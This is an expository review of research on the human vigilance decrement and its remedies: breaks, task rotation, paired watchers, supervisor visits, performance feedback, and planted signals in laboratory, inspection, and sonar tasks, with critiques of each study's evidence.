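A small experiment suggests that resting and switching tasks may preserve accuracy in different ways. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025), 45 students pressed a key for every digit except 3 for about half an hour. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a Stroop task (a standard test of attention), and others continued the digit task. Only those who continued without a change became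 significantly less accurate.

The researchers then fitted a model that separates how fast people gather evidence from how much they require before deciding. After the film, students gathered the evidence for holding back as fast as before. After the Stroop task, they gathered it more slowly but waited for more of it. If this is right, rest preserved students' ability to discriminate, while the change of task made them cautious enough to hide a decline in it. But each group had only 13 to 17 people, and the increase in caution after the Stroop task was not clearly larger than in the group that carried on. Mind-wandering kept increasing in all three groups, which fits poorly with the view that a change of task works by relieving boredom.

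### Rotation and second tasks

European airports already rotate screeners, who can load trays or search bags between 20-minute stretches of viewing X-ray images. These jobs involve moving about and handling objects, so they should bring some relief under either theory. Searching bags may also teach screeners which objects make the shapes they see on screen.

The experiments described so far do not isolate the effect of rotation. In Buser and colleagues' simulation, no screener moved to another post. Checkpoint records cannot isolate the effect either if every screener rotates, because there is no comparison group. A proper test would keep screening periods the same length, vary only what screeners do between them, and compare their hits and false alarms afterwards.

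*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of 18 kinds of remedy and rated changes of task among the most sustainable for real workplaces. That rating is mainly about what workplaces can keep up, so it remains unclear how much rotation would improve detection. For now, it seems wise to choose a second job unlike the first. Moving a screener from X-ray images to a bank of security cameras would resemble Helton and Russell's switch from ovals to letters, which protected sensitivity in only one of their two experiments.

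Adding a second task during the watch is riskier. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Harry Jerison in which people monitored three displays at once and their detection declined from the first signal. In earlier work, Helton and Russell found that holding letters or positions in memory made the decline steeper. In 2004, Caggiano and Parasuraman found a decline when people combined a spatial watch with a spatial memory task, but not when the memory task was verbal. A very different second task may therefore do little harm, but it is a poor substitute for a break from the watch.

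### Two people on one watch

An organisation can have two people look for the same signals instead of trying to keep one person alert. In Bergum and Lehr's experiment I, 42 trainees spent 90 minutes watching the ring of lamps, which gave 24 signals an hour. A third worked alone. Another third sat in pairs and could talk about anything except the signals, and the researchers scored each person separately. The last third also sat in pairs but could talk about the signals too, and the researchers scored each pair as a unit.

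Detection fell in the second half-hour and stayed low among people working alone, but it stayed high throughout among pairs who shared the task. It also declined among people who sat together without sharing the task, and they did not do significantly better than those who worked alone.

Simple probability predicts most of the gain from sharing. If each watcher detects a share p of the signals, and one watcher's misses are unrelated to the other's, both miss a signal with probability (1 − p)². The pair therefore detects

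1 − (1 − p)² = p + p(1 − p)

so the second watcher adds p(1 − p). Bergum and Lehr's statistical analysis implies that the pairs detected about 21 percentage points more than people working alone. Since no pair can detect more than 100 percent, people working alone averaged 79 percent at most. At 79 percent, the formula predicts a gain of 17 points, and at 70 percent it predicts the full 21. It also predicts a flatter curve. If each watcher's detection falls from 85 to 75 percent, the pair's falls only from 98 to 94. So the pairs could have done this well without either person being any more alert.

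The formula overstates the gain if partners tend to miss the same signals. Wiener (1963), in *On the probability of detection of a signal by multiple monitors*, warned that treating watchers' detections as independent is probably unjustified and exaggerates the value of a larger team. A faint signal is hard for everyone to see, and two people who started together may tire together. If r is the correlation between their misses, the gain shrinks to (1 − r) × p(1 − p). Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, show that an ideal group's performance depends on both the number of members and the correlation between their observations.

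Bergum and Lehr (1962), in *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring*, found a related kind of dependence. In experiments II and III, each with 40 trainees, it was again the case that people who sat in pairs without discussing the signals did no better overall than people working alone, whether there were 24 signals an hour or 6. But partners' scores resembled each other, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.77. Bergum and Lehr suggested that some pairs talked more than others. The correlations also suggest that poor watchers ended up beside other poor watchers, which lowers the gain that probability would predict for an average pair, but they do not show that partners missed the same signals.

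Discussing the signals may still have some real benefit, but experiment I is weak evidence for it. Fourteen people working alone and seven pairs should give 21 scores, yet the analysis contains 28. Either the researchers counted each pair's score twice, which would overstate the statistical significance, or the stated number of trainees is wrong.

The rule for combining reports matters as much as the number of people. The table starts from a watcher with a hit rate of 85 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

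| | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One watcher | 85% | 5% |
| Either of two may report, errors unrelated | 97.8% | 9.8% |
| Either of two may report, errors correlated at 0.3 | 93.9% | 8.3% |
| Both must report, errors unrelated | 72.3% | 0.3% |
| Both must report, errors correlated at 0.3 | 76.1% | 1.7% |

Letting either person report nearly doubles the false alarms, but it is still much better than asking one person to report more readily. A single watcher with the same sensitivity would have to accept 25 percent false alarms to reach 97.8 percent hits. *Team Size and Decision Rule in the Performance of Simulated Monitoring Teams* found the same trade-off in real responses by combining the records of people who had worked alone into teams of two to five. Teams in which any member could report caught the most signals, while teams in which everyone had to agree raised no false alarms.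 Since the members had never worked together, the differences came entirely from the rule.

A second watcher doubles the staff a post needs. In the earlier estimates, someone working for an hour between breaks detected about 78 percent of signals, and adding a second person whose misses were unrelated would raise that to 95 percent. Breaks every 20 minutes added about 3 points for nearly 30 percent more staff. Pairing therefore catches more signals per extra person, unless partners miss many of the same ones. In *Multiple Monitors and Knowledge of Results in Vigilance: The Decrement Still Wins*, an experiment that combined pairs with feedback, pairing did not eliminate the decline.

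### Visits from an officer

Supervision produced Bergum and Lehr's largest effect. In experiment XIII, trainees kept watch for 135 minutes, with 12 signals an hour. Half were told that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would visit their booth from time to time. The visitor came about four times, stayed until at least one signal had appeared and pointed out any the trainee missed. The other trainees had no visits and were told they could do whatever they liked as long as it did not interfere with detecting signals.

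Detection declined in both groups, but the supervised trainees did better throughout. By the last period they were about 46 percentage points ahead, a wider gap than rest had produced. The visitor's rank made no significant difference. The researchers describe 40 trainees but analyze data from only 30, and they do not explain why.

Some of the advantage came from the visits themselves. An officer entered only when no signal was due and left only after one had come, so an observant trainee could have learned that a visit meant a signal was coming. But if each visit covered only one signal, the visits included just four of the 27 signals, or 15 percent, so even perfect detection during them would explain at most a third of the final gap.

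The rest of the gap could have several causes. A visit breaks the monotony, as a telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment. It also brings feedback and the prospect of embarrassment in front of a superior. Bergum and Lehr emphasise the prospect of embarrassment. In their comparison, people sitting in pairs made 69 percent as many errors as their control group. The figure was 41 percent in another researcher's experiment, where the experimenter stayed in the room, and 36 percent for supervised trainees. One would expect this order if people try harder when being seen to fail matters more, although the figures come from separate experiments.

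Exhausted capacity alone does not easily explain the result. Supervised trainees watched the same lamps for just as long, without extra rest, so much of the other group's decline must have come from making less effort than they could have. The permissive instructions may have encouraged this. The experiment also gives no false alarm rates. Officers pointed out misses, which gave trainees a reason to press the button whenever they were in doubt, so some of the extra detections may reflect a lower threshold for responding.

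Experiment XIV combined supervision, pairing and rest in four ways over 150 minutes. Pairs with supervision and no breaks detected the most signals, followed by pairs with both supervision and breaks, pairs with breaks alone, and supervised individuals with breaks. The differences were not significant, and detection declined only slightly in any group. Breaks may have seemed to add little because partners took them at different times, which left one person watching alone for much of the session. Every group had some combination of these measures, so the experiment cannot show how much they improved detection over ordinary watching. It suggests that two people with occasional visits from a supervisor can keep detection high for two and a half hours without a rest, at least on a task this simple.

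## Feedback on performance

The officers who visited the booths at Fort Bliss pointed out the signals that trainees missed. Psychologists call such information feedback, or knowledge of results. A light or a recorded voice can also supply it. Feedback has improved detection in many laboratory experiments, but not all. How much it helps seems to depend on its content and on how much watchers still have to learn.

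### What different kinds of feedback tell the watcher

The most detailed feedback follows each response. When Szalma (1997) trained watchers, a recorded voice told them about their hits, false alarms and misses. Being told about a hit confirms what a signal looks like, and being told about a false alarm shows what can be mistaken for one. Being told about a miss also corrects the watcher's estimate of how common signals are. A watcher who detects 18 of the 24 signals in an hour, and hears nothing about the other six, will tend to think there were only 18.

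Complete feedback covers every hit, miss and false alarm. Partial feedback may leave out some types of outcome, or it may cover only some of the signals, chosen at random. In *Training for vigilance*, Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006) compared feedback on hits alone, false alarms alone and misses alone with feedback on all three.

A periodic summary gives watchers a single score for several minutes' work. It shows whether their performance is declining but not which items they got wrong. One such score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The watcher in the earlier example, who began with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, would start with a score of 80. An hour later, the score would be 73 if the watcher's threshold for reporting had risen, or 65 if sensitivity had dropped. The watcher could not tell from either score whether to report more readily or look more carefully.

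Feedback can also be false. Experimenters sometimes report "hits" and "misses" that are random or otherwise unrelated to what participants did, and let them believe the results are real.

### Teaching or motivating

Feedback could improve detection by teaching people what a signal looks like and how often to expect one. It could also make them try harder, because they want a good score or dislike a bad one. Any learning should last after the feedback stops, but extra effort would probably fade. False feedback should teach people nothing useful, but it might still motivate them.

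False feedback often helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) cites three experiments from the 1960s in which it did. This is good evidence that feedback does more than teach, but it does not prove that the rest of its effect is motivation. People who are told at random moments that they have missed a signal may conclude that signals are common and lower their threshold for reporting them, which would raise their hits without extra effort. False feedback can also fail to help, as in a 1999 experiment by Helton and colleagues that gave people false reports of failure.

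Cues offer another way to separate the explanations. A cue warns the watcher that a signal is coming, while feedback comes after the response. A cue cannot convey praise or blame, so if people learn as much from cues as from feedback, they probably do not need praise or blame to learn.

*The Use of Cuing in Training Tasks* (Annett and Clarkson, 1964) compared five training aids for the US Navy, which wanted better training for sonar and radar operators. At the University of Sheffield, 100 people listened for faint pips in steady noise, with 30 pips in each five-minute session. Everyone took a test, trained for three sessions with one of the aids, rested for ten minutes and then took two more tests without any aid. The table shows the share of pips detected and the share of key presses that were false.

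| Aid during training | Pips detected, before and after | False presses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A light just before every pip | 31.5% → 45.7% | 29.7% → 25.7% |
| A light two seconds after every pip | 29.9% → 44.5% | 33.3% → 36.0% |
| A green or red light after each press | 36.2% → 46.9% | 15.9% → 28.1% |
| A light before a pip only if the listener missed the last one | 29.1% → 33.8% | 32.3% → 35.4% |
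| The previous two aids together | 35.5% → 47.8% | 25.8% → 26.8% |

Annett and Clarkson combined misses and false alarms into one measure of how much one could learn about the pips from a listener's key presses. By this measure, listeners improved if a light had marked every pip, either before or after it. Those who had seen only green and red lights after their own presses, and so never found out which pips they had missed, did not improve significantly. Earl Wiener had found a similar pattern with a visual task in 1962. When he told watchers only about their hits and false alarms, they raised more false alarms after training, but when he also told them about their misses, they raised fewer.

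Annett and Clarkson concluded that feedback works in such tasks only through the information it gives. Their results suggest that telling people about their misses matters, but they make feedback after each press look weaker than it is. The group given this feedback happened to begin with unusually few false presses, so some of the later increase was probably a return to normal. The researchers also report that the group's detections fell from 15.9 pips in the first of the two final tests to 7.1 in the second, a far steeper drop than in any other group. The second number must be a mistake, because the group detected 46.9 percent of the pips over the two tests, which would require about 12 in the second.

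Cues can also help without teaching anything, because while they last the watcher has to look closely only when a signal is due. In 1999 Hitchcock and colleagues compared reliable cues with feedback to find out whether watching is tiring because of the looking itself or because of the struggle against boredom. According to *Vigilance, Workload, and Boredom*, they showed that people's workload could fall while their boredom stayed the same. *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003), from the University of Cincinnati, reports a later experiment in which cues were sometimes wrong. By the end of the session, people with fully reliable cues did best, followed by those with 80 percent reliable cues, 40 percent reliable cues and no cues. Feedback can't provide this relief from constant looking, because it comes too late to tell anyone when to look. The better evidence that feedback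 teaches therefore comes from Sheffield, where the final tests had no lights.

### A recent direct test

Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate the informational and motivational effects of feedback. They analysed data from 119 students who watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and pressed a key when the two digits were equal or differed by one. Such numbers appeared about twice a minute. One group saw the word "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm", along with their response time in milliseconds. Another saw a happy face after a hit and an angry face after a miss or a false alarm. Of the three comparison groups, one saw only the word "Saved" after each key press, one saw a neutral face, and one had no feedback.

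The students who saw words and times responded faster than those with no feedback, and no other difference in speed between groups was significant. The groups did not differ in hits, false alarms, or their later ratings of interest, effort and pressure. Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback works through the quality of the information it gives.

The experiment is weaker support for this than it seems. Watchers know whether they have just pressed the key, so an angry face means a false alarm if they have and a miss if they haven't. The faces therefore gave the same information about accuracy as the words. Only one group was shown response times, so the result may show only that people speed up when they can see how fast they are. The experiment also cannot show whether feedback prevents a decline, because hits rose and false alarms fell over the half-hour.

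### Red and green lights at Fort Bliss

In experiment VIII, Bergum and Lehr put two small indicators in the middle of the ring of lamps. One glowed green when a trainee caught a signal, and the other glowed red when the trainee missed one. During an hour-long session with 12 signals, 20 trainees got this feedback on every signal, 20 got it on a random half, and 20 got none. After a 20-minute rest, everyone watched for another 90 minutes without feedback.

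During the first hour, trainees with complete feedback detected the most signals and those without feedback detected the fewest, but the differences were not significant. Detection declined overall. In the 90 minutes without lights, the groups again did not differ significantly, so feedback had no detectable lasting benefit.

With only 12 signals for each trainee in the first hour, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The trainees also had little to learn, since a lamp that fails to light looks much the same every time. The faint pips in Sheffield were harder to recognise, which may be why training with feedback or cues helped more there. Robison and colleagues describe other experiments in which the benefit lasted. In one, soldiers who had trained with feedback to spot improvised bombs did better in a later test without feedback, although their detection still declined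 during the test.

Trainees at Fort Bliss got more information from the lights than from the officers' few visits, yet the visits improved detection far more. This fits the researchers' emphasis on embarrassment. A score alone may not create the same pressure. In experiment XII, the researchers read out trainees' scores from a short pretest in front of three others before a long watch, which made no significant difference to detection.

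In experiment IX, trainees earned 20 cents for each signal they caught and lost 20 cents for each one they missed. They did better than unpaid trainees for the first 20 minutes but not for the next 40. In a second, unpaid session, they started level with the others but then did significantly worse. If feedback works mainly as a reward, taking it away could harm performance in a similar way.

### Scores every minute and a half

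The strongest recent evidence that feedback can slow the decline comes from experiments by Robison and colleagues. Students watched characters flash on a screen about once a second, for 40 milliseconds each, and pressed a key when they saw a 0 but not a D or a backward D. One character in six was a 0. After every 90 characters, the task stopped for ten seconds. During this break, students in the feedback group saw their hit rate minus their false alarm rate as a percentage, while the others saw only a countdown.

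The first experiment had 595 students at the University of Texas at Arlington and Arizona State University, who worked for nine minutes. The second had 99 students at Arlington, who worked for 18 minutes. The third had 281 students at the University of Notre Dame, who also worked for 18 minutes. The table compares feedback with no feedback, using only the first half of the third experiment.

| Experiment | Extra hits with feedback | d' lost per block without feedback | d' lost per block with feedback |
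|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 percentage points | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Second | 13 percentage points | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Third | Less than 1 percentage point | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In the first two experiments, feedback raised detection and slowed its decline. Students who received feedback had higher sensitivity and raised no more false alarms than the others, so they were not simply more willing to press the key. Their threshold for reporting a 0 also rose less as the task went on.

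Robison and colleagues overstate their results when they write at one point that feedback eliminated the decline. In the first experiment, students who saw a score after the first block improved in the second, which hid a later decline. Their sensitivity fell between the second block and the last, though less than that of students without feedback. In the second experiment, sensitivity fell significantly in both groups. The students in the first experiment had also received scores on other tests earlier in the session, including how they ranked against other people, so that experiment tested more than the scores between blocks.

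The researchers designed the third experiment to test whether the benefit of feedback would last if the scores stopped halfway. Some students saw scores throughout, some only in the first half and some never. But feedback made no significant difference to the level of performance or to its decline, even while it lasted. All three groups reported a similar drop in motivation. The researchers' rule for removing extreme scores excluded 26 students from the group whose feedback stopped halfway and only two from each of the others, so that group is hard to compare with the rest.

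### Who benefited

Notre Dame is much more selective than the other two universities, and its students did better on the task with or without feedback. They also scored more than a standard deviation higher on three reasoning tests (completing patterns, continuing number series and finding the odd set of letters). Robison and colleagues therefore combined the first and third experiments to see whether reasoning ability changed the effect of feedback. Feedback helped students with the lowest reasoning scores most and made almost no difference to those with the highest.

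They suggest that people who reason well are better at noticing when their own performance slips, so they learn little from a score. These students may also have done so well without feedback that they had less room to improve. Alternatively, feedback may remind people of the goal of the task, which people with lower scores may be more likely to lose sight of.

However, the researchers thought of this analysis only after the third experiment had shown no effect, and differences between the universities may have distorted it. The model they describe includes reasoning scores but not which university a student attended. Its estimate of the average benefit of feedback is 0.65 or more in d', but an average should not be larger than both of the figures that went into it, which were 0.39 in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the third. The result is a good reason to test feedback on people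 of different abilities within one institution, but it does not yet justify giving feedback only to weaker watchers.

### A flatter decline without rest

The first two experiments are hard to reconcile with the theory that watching uses up a limited capacity. On this theory, feedback might persuade people to use more of their capacity, which would raise their detection throughout the watch. But it could not restore what they had used, and working harder should, if anything, drain it sooner. People given feedback should start with higher detection and decline at least as fast as people without it. Instead, they declined more slowly, although both groups had the same ten-second pauses. Robison and colleagues infer that capacity stays roughly constant and that people gradually shift some of it to other thoughts, unless seeing a score prompts them to shift it back to the task.

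Defenders of the theory can reply that people start a watch with capacity to spare. Suppose capacity falls from 100 units to 80 during a session. A watcher who always uses 70 percent of it goes from 70 units to 56, so performance drops. A watcher who tracks the score could use 72 percent at the start and 90 percent at the end, which is 72 units both times, so performance would hold steady.

Robison and colleagues accept that something like this is possible. It could not continue indefinitely, because nobody can use more than their full capacity. If the reply is right, the performance of people who get feedback should eventually decline too, and sooner on a harder task. Sessions of 9 and 18 minutes may be too short to show this.

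Other replies are less convincing. People might recover some capacity even in ten-second pauses, but it is unclear why they would recover more after seeing a score. Feedback might make the task easier by helping people do it more efficiently, but then a difficult visual judgment would have to become almost automatic within 10 or 20 minutes. On balance, these experiments favour the view that people hold back or redirect effort, at least in short sessions, but they do not rule out a loss of capacity over a long shift.

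### Feedback when attention slips

Software could give feedback only when attention seems to be failing. Steinkrauss, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) tested this in three online experiments in *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*. People had to press a key for pictures of cities, which made up 85 percent of the images, but not for pictures of mountains. In this sort of task, unusually fast responses often come before errors. When someone gave three correct responses much faster than their average, the software showed "Correct!" or "Incorrect" after each of the next five pictures.

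In the second experiment, the software showed feedback after only half of these fast spells. People slowed down by 65 milliseconds after feedback and by 29 milliseconds without it. In the third, which had 353 people, the effect was smaller but still significant. Yet slowing down did not make people more accurate. Their error rate on mountains rose from 28 to 35.5 percent after a fast spell, and feedback did not significantly change that increase. People also tended to find the feedback more annoying than helpful. In an earlier pilot, alerts to focus had annoyed some people so much that they quit.

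These experiments conflict less with the results from Texas and Arizona than they appear to. People had to respond to most of the pictures, so their errors probably had more to do with haste than with failing to notice a rare signal. The feedback also gave them little information about those errors. Mountains made up 15 percent of the pictures, so a run of five would contain no mountain about 44 percent of the time, and people almost always responded correctly to cities. Much of the feedback must have been "Correct!" after an easy picture. A longer summary gives people a better idea of how they are doing, and it can appear in a natural pause instead of interrupting the watch.

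### Feedback at work

Industrial inspectors are among the few people for whom researchers have studied feedback in real work. Gramopadhye and Wilson (1997), in *Noise, feedback training, and visual inspection performance*, write that information about errors and times has consistently helped inspectors. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density*, by Drury and Addison, used ten months of records from inspectors of glass items on a production line. After twelve weeks, the inspectors began to receive faster feedback, and the share of faults they missed fell by half.

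Drury and Addison analysed the records with signal detection theory and found that the faults had become easier for the inspectors to detect, so the inspectors had not simply begun rejecting more glass. The gain was large. For the watcher in the earlier example, halving the misses without any more false alarms would raise d' from 2.68 to 3.08. But the study compared the same group before and after a change, so something else at the factory could have contributed. The overall figures also do not show whether performance declined less during a shift. Still, the study is better evidence for the practical value of feedback than any of the short laboratory tasks provide, because the inspectors were doing their normal job for months.

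A factory can give this kind of feedback because someone can examine the glass again and find the faults that an inspector passed. In many other jobs, nobody knows the right answer in time. A cancer that a mammogram reader missed may take years to cause symptoms, and a weapon that gets through an airport checkpoint may never be discovered.

Feedback can mislead people if it covers only the items they report. Suppose one item in a hundred is a signal, and a watcher has a hit rate of 85 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Among 10,000 items, the watcher correctly reports 85 signals and wrongly reports 495 harmless items. If colleagues investigate each report and pass on the result, 85 percent of the feedback will be about false alarms, and none will be about the 15 signals the watcher missed. The watcher could easily learn to report less, even where a miss does much more harm than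 a false alarm.

Checking a sample of the items the watcher passed would correct this, but only slowly. Those 15 missed signals are among 9,420 passed items, so a random check of 500 would find fewer than one on average. A second reviewer may miss the same signals, and then the feedback would be wrong. The organisation knows the right answer for a planted signal in advance, so it can tell the watcher about a hit or a miss straight away.

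## Planted signals in laboratory and sonar experiments

Besides allowing immediate feedback, planting makes signals more common, and people who meet signals more often tend to report them more readily.

The US Naval Research Laboratory published one of the first tests of planted signals, Garvey, Taylor and Newlin's *The Use of "Artificial Signals" to Enhance Monitoring Performance* (1959). Bergum and Lehr report that watchers could not tell the planted signals from the real ones, and that planting improved their detection of the real ones. C. H. Baker tried the same remedy in 1960, in *Maintaining the Level of Vigilance by Means of Artificial Signals*. *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes Baker's later explanation of the decline in vigilance as a vicious circle. A watcher who misses a signal underestimates how often signals come, expects fewer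 of them and so misses more. Planted signals could break this circle by making signals more frequent, as could feedback that shows watchers which planted signals they missed.

Planting signals is only worthwhile if people then detect more of the real ones. Suppose an hour's work contains 8 real signals and 40 planted ones that are easy to spot. A watcher who catches 95 percent of the planted signals and 40 percent of the real ones has caught 86 percent overall, which looks excellent even though the watcher missed most of the real signals.

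The same problem arises when planted signals are used to measure performance. If someone catches 24 of 40 planted signals in an hour, their true detection rate is probably within about 15 points of 60 percent. After ten such hours, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Few real jobs could provide such a precise figure any other way. But the figure applies to real signals only if they are as hard to detect as the planted ones.

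### Wilkinson's tones

Robert Wilkinson's 1964 paper, *Artificial "Signals" as an Aid to an Inspection Task*, separated several possible reasons why planting signals might help. According to Reece, people listened to half-second tones against white noise and had to report the occasional tone that lasted only 0.37 seconds. Eight of these came in an hour. In some sessions Wilkinson planted another 40 tones, so that a signal, real or planted, came every 75 seconds on average instead of every seven and a half minutes.

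Each person did a one-hour session a day for five days. Three sessions had no planted tones, and the other two had one of four kinds of planting. The table shows the share of the eight real signals that people detected.

| Planted tones | Feedback | Real signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% |
| 40, identical to the real signals | None | 47% |
| 40, unlike the real signals | Full | 62% |
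| 40, identical to the real signals | Reduced | 72% |
| 40, identical to the real signals | Full | 90% |

The first two rows show that increasing the number of signals, with no other change, raised detection by only 7 points. If listeners caught the planted tones as often as the real ones, they noticed about 23 short tones an hour with planting and 3 without it. Such a small gain from such a large increase counts against the idea that people miss signals mainly because they have learned to expect few.

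Feedback made much more difference. With identical planted tones, reduced feedback added 25 points compared with no feedback, and full feedback added 43. With both planting and full feedback, listeners detected about seven of the eight real signals, up from about three.

Comparing the two kinds of planted tone under full feedback isolates the effect of resemblance to real signals. The unlike tones lasted 0.66 seconds, about a third longer than the normal tone, which was about a third longer than a real signal. The unlike and identical tones were therefore probably about equally hard to notice, yet the detection rate for real signals was 28 points lower among people who had the unlike tones. Reece's thesis reports the opposite result, but Wilkinson's own summary reports better detection with the identical tones.

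Even the unlike tones came with a gain of 22 points over no planting. Feedback on a long tone can hardly teach anyone what a short one sounds like, so this gain probably came from greater effort or closer attention to the length of every tone. The further gain from identical tones fits the view that feedback also teaches people to recognise the signal, as it did for the listeners in Sheffield.

No group received feedback on the eight real signals without planted ones, so the experiment can't show whether feedback alone would have worked as well. This gap matters more for theory than for practice, because an employer who already knew which items were real signals would not need anyone to watch for them.

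Listeners also raised more false alarms when tones were planted, and Wilkinson concluded that their threshold for reporting had dropped. A lower threshold could explain the whole gain in hits only if false alarms rose steeply. If a listener wrongly reported one harmless tone in a thousand, lowering the threshold enough to raise hits from 40 to 90 percent would also raise false reports to 60 in a thousand. A smaller rise would mean that the listener had also become better at telling signals from harmless tones.

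### Planted signals unlike the real ones

Bergum and Lehr suspected that planting would fail if watchers could easily tell planted signals from real ones, and they tested this in experiment X. Eighty trainees watched the ring of lamps for 135 minutes, with 12 real signals an hour. For two groups, a green light in the middle of the ring also came on, 12 times an hour for one group and 6 for the other, and the trainees had to press the button as they would for a real signal. A third group heard a loud tone through earphones 6 times an hour and had to press the button to stop it. The fourth group had only the real signals.

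The researchers left responses to the planted signals out of the analysis. Detection of the real signals declined significantly, and the four groups did not differ in average detection or in how much it declined. The groups with planted signals tended to do slightly worse than the group without them.

This does not rule out a moderate benefit, because trainees' scores varied so widely that a comparison between two groups of 20 had a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. Wilkinson's unlike tones raised detection by about that much, and they came with full feedback, which the Fort Bliss trainees did not have. So both results could be right.

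Bergum and Lehr thought their planted signals had amounted to a second task. The green light was far brighter than the lamps and in a different place, and the tone was heard rather than seen, so a trainee could respond to every planted signal without looking at the ring. They also argued that planting signals identical to real ones, as Garvey did, simply raises the signal rate. That is a fair description of planting without feedback, but Wilkinson's results show that adding feedback makes it a different remedy.

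Recognisable planted signals can still help if people have to attend to the real material to find them. In 1959 Paul Bakan had people listen for certain runs of three digits in a stream of spoken digits. Reece reports that they detected more of these runs when the stream also contained a "6" as an additional signal. They had to listen to every digit to catch the 6. But the session lasted only eight minutes, so the result is weak evidence about long watches.

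In a master's thesis at Saint Mary's University in Canada, *Experimental analysis of artificial signal type and performance feedback delivery schedule*, Prakash (2000) revisited Wilkinson's comparison with a longer watch. Eighty-two students monitored a display for two hours. Real signals made up 2 percent of the items, and planted signals made up 8 percent for the students who received them. Some of these students received planted signals identical to the real ones, and others received distinctly different ones. A machine gave some of them immediate feedback on the planted signals.

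Planted signals identical to the real ones significantly raised detection of real signals. The effect was modest, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in students' scores that the rest of the design did not explain. Feedback significantly affected false alarms but not the average share of real signals detected. How much detection declined over the two hours depended on the combination of conditions. Prakash concludes that immediate feedback and planted signals that closely resemble real ones can both improve detection.

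Prakash and Wilkinson agree that planted signals work better when they match the real ones, and experiment X is consistent with this. But feedback greatly improved detection in Wilkinson's experiment and had no clear effect on average detection in Prakash's. This may be because Wilkinson's listeners had a lot to learn, since they caught fewer than half of the real signals without feedback.

### How many to plant

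Reece tested planted signals without feedback. Thirty students looked at a horizontal line every few seconds for an hour. Most of the lines were 3 centimetres long, and the students pressed a button when they saw a target line of 3.1 centimetres, or 3.2 for the few who could not see the smaller difference. Planted lines were 2 millimetres longer than the target, and students were not supposed to press the button for them. Planted signals usually require a response, but students still had to look closely at these lines to decide that they were too long.

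All three groups of ten had four real signals in each of the first two quarter-hours. One group continued at that rate. The second had seven real signals in the third quarter-hour and ten in the fourth. The third group continued with four real signals per quarter-hour but also had three planted lines in the third quarter-hour and five in the fourth.

Detection fell significantly in the group whose signals stayed at a constant rate, and that group's threshold for reporting rose. In the other two groups, detection did not fall significantly, and the threshold held steady after a small early rise. Eight planted lines seemed to help as much as nine extra real signals.

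That would be a simple remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only 40 chances to detect a signal in the first quarter-hour, and Reece tested for a decline within each group but not for a difference between the groups' declines. Sensitivity, d', dropped from 2.40 to 2.12 in the group with planted lines and from 2.07 to 1.90 in the group without any, so planting did not prevent the drop. The students had also just practised with signals in 9 percent of the items, and the rate then dropped to 1.3 percent, a change that planting partly reversed. Much of the rise in threshold may have been an adjustment to the lower rate.

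Reece's schedule is more interesting than the size of the effect because it plants more signals as the watch goes on, when detection is usually worst. In an earlier experiment, 16 students listened for slightly louder tones over five days, and Reece increased the number of real signals during each 90-minute session. Detection remained steady from the first day with this increase, whereas with a constant number of signals it declined on each of the first three days and levelled off only on the last two. The threshold still rose somewhat with the increasing number, and Reece thought a steeper increase in signals would have kept it flatter.

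More signals do not always improve detection. Bergum and Lehr had 80 trainees watch for 45 minutes at 24 signals an hour and 45 minutes at 6 an hour, some starting with the higher rate and others with the lower. Half watched the ring of lamps, and half watched a meter whose pointer occasionally swung to the right. The higher rate improved detection on the lamps but made no significant difference on the meter, where trainees caught 95 percent of signals and had little room to improve. Starting at the higher rate did not improve detection after the rate dropped, which suggests that an organisation would have to keep planting signals to keep the benefit.

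Too many planted signals may do harm. In a 1965 experiment summarised by Reece, Budin found that a few planted signals helped keep performance stable but a large number made it decline more. Reece counts both signals that people must report and signals they must ignore, and people may tire sooner of the ones they must ignore.

Very rare reminders seem to achieve little. In 1968 Baker and O'Hanlon gave people a 90-minute task of spotting brighter flashes and put a second, identical display beside the first. One group could switch on the second display whenever they liked to see 14 flashes, two of which were signals. For another group it came on automatically every half-hour. A third group saw it just as often but without any signals, and a fourth never saw it. People were more likely to detect the first signal after the display came on than signals at other times, but the groups did not differ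 in average detection. Reminding people what a signal looks like did not keep them alert for the next half-hour. The second display was also separate from the material they were watching, so it could not make them search that material more carefully.

### Sonar operators

Robert Mackie, who had doubts in 1987 about recommending countermeasures, later worked with two colleagues on the most practical test of planted signals in this line of research. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) describe a job in which it is very hard to stay alert. Sonar operators look for weak or fleeting traces on a display, real targets are extremely rare, and operators usually don't learn how well they are doing.

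In four experiments, people searched a sonar display with and without planted signals and feedback. The main measure was how long they took to detect a target. Planted signals with feedback markedly shortened detection times in all four experiments, and the advantage generally grew as the watch went on. The combination therefore improved performance overall and reduced its decline during the watch. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar system.

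Detection time is a suitable measure for sonar work because a submarine that an operator notices late may already be dangerously close. But a lower threshold for reporting can shorten detection time without any gain in sensitivity. Suppose a target's trace grows clearer by 0.1 standard deviations (the units of d') each minute. An operator whose threshold drops by 0.3 will report the target three minutes sooner, but will also report more harmless traces.

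Mackie and colleagues therefore looked at false alarms too. Using signal detection theory, they found that people's threshold for reporting had indeed dropped, but that people had also become better at telling targets from everything else. False alarms increased modestly, which the researchers judged tolerable given how much sooner people found targets. People also quickly recognised most of their false alarms and reported them as such. The same increase would do more harm in a job where reports are harder to withdraw.

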